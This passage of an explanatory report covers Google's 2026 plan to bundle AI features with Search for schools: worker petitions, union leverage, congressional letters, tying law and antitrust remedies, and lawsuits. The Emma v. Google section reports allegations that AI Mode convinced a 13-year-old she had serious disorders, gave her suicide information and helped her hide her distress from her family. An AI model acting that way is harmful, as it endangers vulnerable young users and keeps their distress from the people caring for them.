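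The longer-term risk to Google may be larger. If its managers still see students as future customers, as some employees did in the 2020 presentation, Google would suffer a real loss when a generation of students in two of the country's biggest cities learned to search with something else, even if revenue fell little at first. The workers' third argument is therefore the most likely to persuade executives, although it depends on districts doing what they have so far only talked about.

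### Whether Google could do what they ask

Google can grant the workers' request only if it can turn off the AI in Search without breaking the rest. Neither Koul nor Rose addresses this in the remarks Young quotes, and none of the three arguments addresses Phillips's statement that Search and AI are "deeply integrated". That is a pity, because Google's software engineers are among the few people who could say how much work the separation would take.

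The signatories have ordinary reasons to keep quiet. Employees normally have to keep technical details confidential, and many of those who signed may know no more than an outsider about how Search works internally. The subject is also legally sensitive if Tracy Pizzo is right that an off switch would weaken Google's position against the publishers who sued it.

The signatures are therefore only weak evidence that the separation is feasible. Hundreds of Google workers are unlikely to have signed something they knew to be impossible, but they may have signed because they agreed with the aim. Google's Web filter, which shows links without summaries, remains much better evidence.

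### Management's response

Pichai, Reid and Phillips are not known to have replied publicly to the petition. Some coverage of it quotes Google as saying its approach "isn't final", but Google said this about the plan in general. Six days after the petition came out, the company was still defending the tie between Search and AI.

Google's managers have often not responded publicly to petitions. Fortune (2022) reported on one that the union sent to Pichai and other executives after the Supreme Court ended the national right to abortion. The petition's demands included abortion benefits for contract workers. Bloomberg's *Google Employees Call on Company to End ICE, CBP Contracts* (2026) covered another, about Google's work for two immigration agencies.

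| Petition | Signatures reported | Response reported at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion rights and data, August 2022 | More than 650 | No reply two days after the union sent it |
| Immigration contracts, February 2026 | More than 900 | Google declined to comment |
| Job security, July 2026 | More than 4,500 | Pichai did not meet the union, but one of his staff did |
| "Let Students Search", November 2026 | More than 500, later 550 | No public reply found |

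The July petition got the furthest. Quartz reported that about 20 workers took copies to the offices of three senior executives, found none of the executives in, and slid the copies under their doors. More than 100 people then rallied outside the headquarters in Mountain View, California. According to KQED's *4,500 Google Employees Demand Job Security Amid Big Tech Layoffs* (2026), union leaders described their conversation with Pichai's staff member as productive. Google did not respond to KQED's questions.

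The union had also asked Google to offer voluntary exit packages, which pay employees who choose to leave, so that fewer people would be laid off. In *Googlers for Job Security*, the union says Google has offered these packages to more than 70,000 employees, and takes this as a sign that its campaign is working. The union quotes Pichai as saying the company introduced them after listening to employees.

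That is some evidence that pressure from staff can work, though the packages also helped Google reduce its workforce with less bad feeling. Managers have more reason to resist the schools petition. To grant it, they would have to build and maintain a version of Search without a feature they are promoting everywhere else, and take back what they had told the press about integration.

### What power the union has

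The Alphabet Workers Union does not bargain for most Google staff. Under US law, an employer generally has to negotiate with a union only after most workers in a defined group, such as one office or one type of job, have chosen it to represent them. The union has about 1,400 members in a company of nearly 191,000 people, so it depends mainly on petitions, rallies, publicity and legal complaints.

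The Alphabet Workers Union has formal bargaining rights in a few places. The union says its first contract covered a group of writers and visual designers who work on Google's help centres. Their employer was Accenture, a consulting company that supplies staff to Google, so Accenture, not Google, signed the two-year contract.

Even a union that represented every Google employee could not force the company to negotiate over the AI in Search. An employer's duty to bargain covers pay, hours and working conditions, but generally not the design of its products. If the plan led to layoffs in the education team, the union could demand talks about the effects on jobs, but those talks would come too late to help schools.

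The law is more useful in protecting workers who speak out. Employees may act together over their working conditions whether or not their employer recognises a union. Workers who object only to a product have weaker protection, so the petition's argument about jobs may give its signatories some legal protection as well as a way to persuade managers. It isn't known whether the union intended this.

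The Alphabet Workers Union has already used these protections. It filed a complaint after Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, repeatedly told employees not to discuss the US government's antitrust case over Search "internally or externally". Google replied that the instruction covered only speaking on the company's behalf. The union announced a settlement shortly before the court began hearings on how to remedy Google's monopoly. Under the settlement, employees received a notice of their right to organise and to discuss the case. This should make it somewhat safer for workers to criticise the schools plan, but it does not oblige Google to listen to them.

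Google's employees have changed a major company decision before, despite having no formal bargaining power. In 2018 they objected to Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage with AI. Management at first refused to back down, but did so after an open letter, several resignations and growing anger among staff (Nolan, 2026, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*). By May 2026 Google had a new AI contract with the Pentagon despite renewed protest, and Nolan judged that employees' leverage now appeared limited.

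In the same month, staff at the UK offices of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, sought formal recognition by voting to unionise over its military work (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). The campaign over schools had not gone nearly as far by early December. It had about 550 names and two engineers willing to speak publicly, but no resignations or threats to stop work had been reported.

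## Lawmakers, unions and the courts

By early December 2026 members of Congress had asked Google to let schools have Search without AI, and families had filed two lawsuits over AI in its school products. None of this had yet required Google to change the 3 November plan. The lawmakers' letters have no legal force, and the lawsuits were at most about a month old. Several critics accuse Google of abusing a monopoly, but US law on tying (supplying one product only with another) fits the plan less well than they suggest.

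### Letters from Congress

On 21 October, before the plan came out, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, sent Sundar Pichai nine questions about Google's use of AI in schools, its research into possible harm to children, and its safeguards. Keith (2026), in *Hawley, Blumenthal Press Google on AI Risks in Schools*, reported that the senators were worried about children coming to depend on AI for schoolwork and emotional support. They wanted answers by 2 November, the day Phillips briefed reporters on the plan. That may be a coincidence, because Google had been under pressure since August and probably needed more than twelve days to prepare a change to four products.

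Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote to Pichai about the plan on 9 November, two days before the protests. In a press release carried by Targeted News Service, he demanded that Google reverse the policy. He accused Google of putting schools in an "impossible position", according to CBS News' *Google faces mounting backlash for controversial AI school policy* (2026). CBS wrongly described the plan as blocking Search for accounts without apps such as Google Classroom, which is not one of the four products that the plan turns off.

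Markey asked whether Google would let schools turn off AI features and chatbots without losing Search. He also asked to see any studies of whether Google's AI tools are safe and how they affect students' mental health, according to EconoTimes' *Markey Asks Alphabet to Keep Google Search Separate From School AI Controls* (2026). Google had already clarified its announcement to say that schools could refuse the chatbot and keep Search. As for the other AI features, an Alphabet spokesperson told CBS that the company could not provide Search to schools without its AI services.

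The request for research could be more useful to districts, because Google disputes Common Sense Media's test results and any tests of its own would give schools something to compare with those results. Google did not immediately comment on Markey's letter and is not known to have answered him since. EconoTimes mentions no deadline for a reply.

On 1 December Representatives Becca Balint, Greg Casar and Pramila Jayapal led nearly 40 members of Congress in asking the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to investigate Google. In their letter, they asked the Justice Department to find out whether Google "is using its search monopoly to entrench its AI products" (Charles, 2026, *Dem Lawmakers Accuse Google of Strong-Arming Schools and Demand a Federal Investigation*). They asked the FTC to look into unfair or deceptive practices and violations of students' privacy by Google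 and other large technology companies.

The three representatives wrote separately to Pichai, asking Google to offer Search without AI. They also asked what data its education tools collect and how it protects students from cognitive decline, emotional dependence and worse academic performance.

Their letter to the agencies also accused Google of "forcing Guided Learning into Google Classroom", as quoted in ABC News' *Google faces lawsuit from parents over AI in schools* (2026). That is overstated, because the plan turns Gemini in Classroom off by default and a district can keep Classroom without Gemini. The accusation is more accurate for Search, because any district that turns on Search will also get some form of AI.

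### What has legal force

A company does not have to reply to a letter from a member of Congress. Congressional committees can issue subpoenas, but these letters came from individual members. The Justice Department and the FTC can also demand documents and go to court, but they decide for themselves whether to open a case.

New York's City Council may get answers from Google sooner. Council member Shekar Krishnan wrote on 1 December that he and the Speaker, Julie Menin, had sent Google a letter and would hold an oversight hearing. The city's charter lets council committees require witnesses to testify under oath. Their testimony could clarify why Google says it can't separate Search from its AI, but the council can't order Google to redesign Search.

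| Action in 2026 | Date | Effect on Google by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Committee vote announced 5 August | None unless Congress passes it |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's letter | 21 October | None; a reply is voluntary |
| *Emma v. Google* | Filed 2 November | Google must respond in court |
| Markey's letter | 9 November | None; a reply is voluntary |
| House members' letters | 1 December | None unless an agency acts |
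| New York City Council hearing | Announced 1 December | None until the council summons witnesses |
| Parents' class action | Filed 1 December | Google must respond in court |

Markey's own bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act, would require AI companies to build safety and privacy safeguards into chatbots for minors, and the Senate Commerce Committee passed it unanimously, according to his office (*Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Committee Passage of His Youth AI Privacy Act*, 2026). The bill might apply to AI Mode, which works like a chatbot, but safeguards for chatbots would not give schools a way to turn the AI off.

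State law may matter more in the short run. California already has a law on companion chatbots, which the family in *Emma v. Google* is using. New York legislators Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores criticised Google's plan in November, at the rally and in an interview, but their comments have no legal effect.

### The teachers' unions

The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), one of the two large US teachers' unions, objects to Google making AI a condition of using Search, but it does not oppose all AI in teaching. In July 2025 it announced a $23 million academy to train teachers to use AI, with money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. These positions are consistent if the union believes teachers should decide how to use AI. Google could point out that all three funders compete with it, though the complaint about Search would be the same without their money.

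Teachers' unions bargain with school districts and have no contract with Google. They can negotiate over whether teachers must use AI or check its answers to students, and they can press districts to block the technology. New York City could help teachers, whatever Google does, by publishing a clear list of the products its moratorium allows.

### Khan's argument and the law on tying

On the day of the announcement, former FTC chair Lina Khan accused Google of using its search monopoly to coerce schools and warned against letting "an unregulated monopolist" control an essential service, Ortutay reported. Khan also wrote that Google was making clear it would punish those who did not comply.

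The closest legal claim is tying. A company that refuses to sell its printers without its ink ties the ink to the printers. Under the usual US rule, a plaintiff must show that:

- the company supplies two separate products
- customers can get the first only if they also take the second
- the company has substantial market power over the first product
- the arrangement affects a substantial amount of business in the market for the second

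If the plaintiff proves all of this, a court can find the tie illegal without a full study of its effects. Software can be an exception. In a 2001 case about Microsoft building its web browser into Windows, a federal appeals court held that courts should weigh the harm to competition against the benefits of combining the two. Google would surely ask for the same treatment, which would make the plaintiff's task harder.

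In *Jefferson Parish Hospital v. Hyde* (1984), the Supreme Court said that whether two things are separate products depends on whether customers want them separately, however closely they work together. Phillips's statement that Search and AI are "deeply integrated" therefore does not settle whether they are one product or two. Many districts want links without AI answers, and some have installed software to get them. People also use chatbots without a search engine attached.

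The case is stronger for AI Mode than for AI Overviews. AI Mode does much the same job as Google's Gemini chatbot, which schools can turn off separately, as Common Sense Media pointed out in July. AI Overviews, which summarize search results, are harder to describe as a separate product. Bing also puts AI answers in its results, and courts tend to treat two things as one product when competitors also supply them together. DuckDuckGo is better evidence for the schools, because it lets users turn the AI off.

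Google can also cite its victory over the online publishers. According to Tracy Pizzo, the judge in that case treated AI Overviews and Search as one product. But the ruling doesn't bind judges in other courts, and schools could offer different evidence about what customers want.

A company can have a monopoly even if customers have alternatives. Judge Amit Mehta found in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in general search, where it handled about 90% of US queries. That finding would help a plaintiff show market power, but schools may depend less on Google Search than that figure suggests. Los Angeles's chief information officer said the district could change its default search engine overnight, while New York would first have to review a replacement for privacy and security. If districts switch easily in early 2027, it will be harder to argue that Google forced them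 to accept AI.

Krishnan wrote that Google has a monopoly on classroom education tools, and Markey also complained about its position in education technology. Mehta's ruling did not cover that market. A plaintiff would have to show that Google's hold on Chromebooks and Classroom forces districts to take AI in Search, even though districts can keep both products and leave Search off.

The biggest problem for a district with a moratorium is showing harm to competitors. Tying law protects competition in the market for the second product. As the Supreme Court explained in *Jefferson Parish*, if a customer would not have taken that product from anyone, the tie takes no business from a competitor. Los Angeles doesn't want students using a competitor's AI either. The district's complaint about losing control is reasonable, but tying law was not designed to address it.

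A company that sells AI tutoring to schools would have a better claim, because a district that gets Guided Learning with Search may see less need to buy another tutor. The House members made this argument in their letter, writing that Google could "leap-frog" competitors that offer AI tutoring. The claim would need evidence that schools are choosing Google's tool over others because it comes with Search, and nobody can have that evidence before the plan takes effect.

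Schools pay nothing for Search, and some courts have rejected tying claims where customers paid nothing extra for the second product. But competition law still applies to free products. Judge Mehta found that Google had a monopoly in search even though users don't pay for it, and Microsoft did not charge separately for its browser. Customers can also lose out by giving up data or getting a worse product. A school that paid nothing would find it hard to claim damages, so it would probably ask for an order making Google change the product.

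Google's best reply is that it has improved a free search engine, as its competitors have, and lets schools refuse it without losing Classroom or their Chromebooks. Competition law does not generally require a company to keep supplying an old version to customers who dislike the new one. The argument is strong against a tying claim from a district that wants no AI.

It is a weaker answer to the House members' other suspicion, that Google is using AI to protect its search monopoly. Chatbots are an alternative to Search, and a student who gets AI answers from Google has less reason to try a competitor's chatbot. The FTC could also act without proving a tie, because Congress gave it wider powers over unfair methods of competition. So critics' best legal option is probably action by the FTC, which they can't force to act.

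### The search monopoly case

Mehta ruled on remedies in September 2025. He barred exclusive contracts for distributing Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app, and ordered Google to share some search data with qualified competitors. He did not make Google sell its Chrome browser. Google appealed in January 2026, and the Justice Department filed its own appeal the next month.

These remedies do little for schools directly. They mainly concern Google's deals with companies that put its products on phones and in browsers, and they do not let school administrators turn off the AI in Search. The data sharing could eventually help another search engine improve its results, which would make it easier for a district to leave Google, but that is unlikely to happen by early 2027.

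In July 2026, Senators Amy Klobuchar and Eric Schmitt introduced the SEARCH Act, which includes remedies proposed in the case, according to MLex's *US senators introduce search engine competition bill* (2026). The bill would ban dominant search engines from paying to be the default and require them to share data and search results, according to Senator Schmitt's office (2026). Like the court's remedies, it would help competitors more than it would change Google's own product.

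The United Kingdom has dealt with AI in Search more directly. AP (2026) reported that in June its Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google to let news sites keep their content out of AI Overviews and other AI services for British users. The order gives that choice to publishers, so a British school would still see the summaries. But it shows that a regulator can set conditions on the AI in Search without first proving that Google tied two products.

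### Emma v. Google

A North Carolina family has sued Google, alleging that AI Mode on a school Chromebook contributed to their 13-year-old daughter's suicidal crisis. The girl, called Emma in the complaint, survived. Bot Mutiny's *Parents Sue Google Over Gemini on School Chromebook* (2026) noted that no court had ruled on any of the allegations.

Accounts differ on when the family sued. Their lawyers give 4 November, and the Chicago protest page on Action Network says Thursday, which would be 5 November. But AFP's *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (2026) says the family filed on Monday, 2 November, as does a *New York Times* report quoted in Slashdot's *Parents Sue Google Over AI Safety Risks On School Chromebooks* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny, the lawyers filed the case on the 2nd and announced it on the 4th, which explains most of the difference. The suit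 was filed only a day before Google's plan came out, so Google is unlikely to have drawn up the plan in response to it.

The family alleges that Emma never looked for a chatbot and that Google's AI appeared in her search results. They say she began using AI Mode heavily in December 2025 and was exchanging thousands of messages a month with it by March 2026. EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the family's lawyers, alleges that the AI persuaded her she had serious psychological disorders, gave her information about suicide and helped her hide her distress from her family. The family also alleges that senior executives knew the Gemini model released in December 2025 was dangerous and rushed it out anyway.

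On 17 March the school's monitoring software, which Google did not make, sent an alert about a document Emma had written, and her parents intervened that evening. EdTech Law Center says the software was set up wrongly, so the alert went to a counsellor who had left the school nine months earlier. The family alleges that Google's own products sent no alert, and that Google gives full chat records to ordinary account holders but withholds them from schools and parents.

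The case against Google and Alphabet is in California's Santa Clara County Superior Court. The family claims that the product had a defective design and that Google failed to warn them, acted negligently, fraudulently concealed the danger and inflicted emotional distress. They also claim that Google breached California's Companion Chatbot Law, which took effect in 2026 and covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. Google may argue that the law doesn't cover AI Mode because it is a search tool. The family's best response would be to point to the alleged pattern of use, thousands of messages a month.

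The family will also have to prove that AI Mode helped cause the crisis. The Common Sense Media test does not settle this, because the researchers ran it months after the alleged events and without school accounts. The chat records would be much better evidence. Google could also point to the school's faulty alerts, though these would not necessarily excuse a defect in Google's product.

Google's formal answer may not have been due by early December, because California normally gives a defendant 30 days to respond after receiving the complaint.

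The suit is relevant to the plan because Emma allegedly used AI Mode, which students would still have in a district that turned on Search but left the Gemini chatbot off.

### The parents' class action

On 1 December parents from eight states sued Google in federal court in Marshall, Texas. They are seeking an order to "eliminate" Gemini from Google's education products, but no money, ABC News reported. EdTech Law Center is one of four organisations representing them. The parents allege that Google knowingly supplied defective products to schools and used a monopoly in education to coerce schools into using its AI, according to Tech Justice Law's *Class Action Lawsuit Demands Google End Compulsory AI Features in Education Setting* (2026).

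Google said in a statement that it builds tools to support learning, not to "maximize screen time or engagement". It said that it gives schools control over the technology in their classrooms and that it would review the claims. In the statement as reported, Google did not explain why that control excludes the AI in Search.

The parents are asking for much more than Markey or Google's workers did. The order they want would remove Gemini even from schools that have chosen it, while a separate switch for the AI in Search would let each district decide. They filed the case as a class action on behalf of students and parents across the country, so a judge must first agree that they can represent them all. Many of those families may want their schools to keep the AI, and Google could use this to oppose the class. The court is unlikely to decide the case before the plan takes effect, though the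 parents could win a temporary order first.
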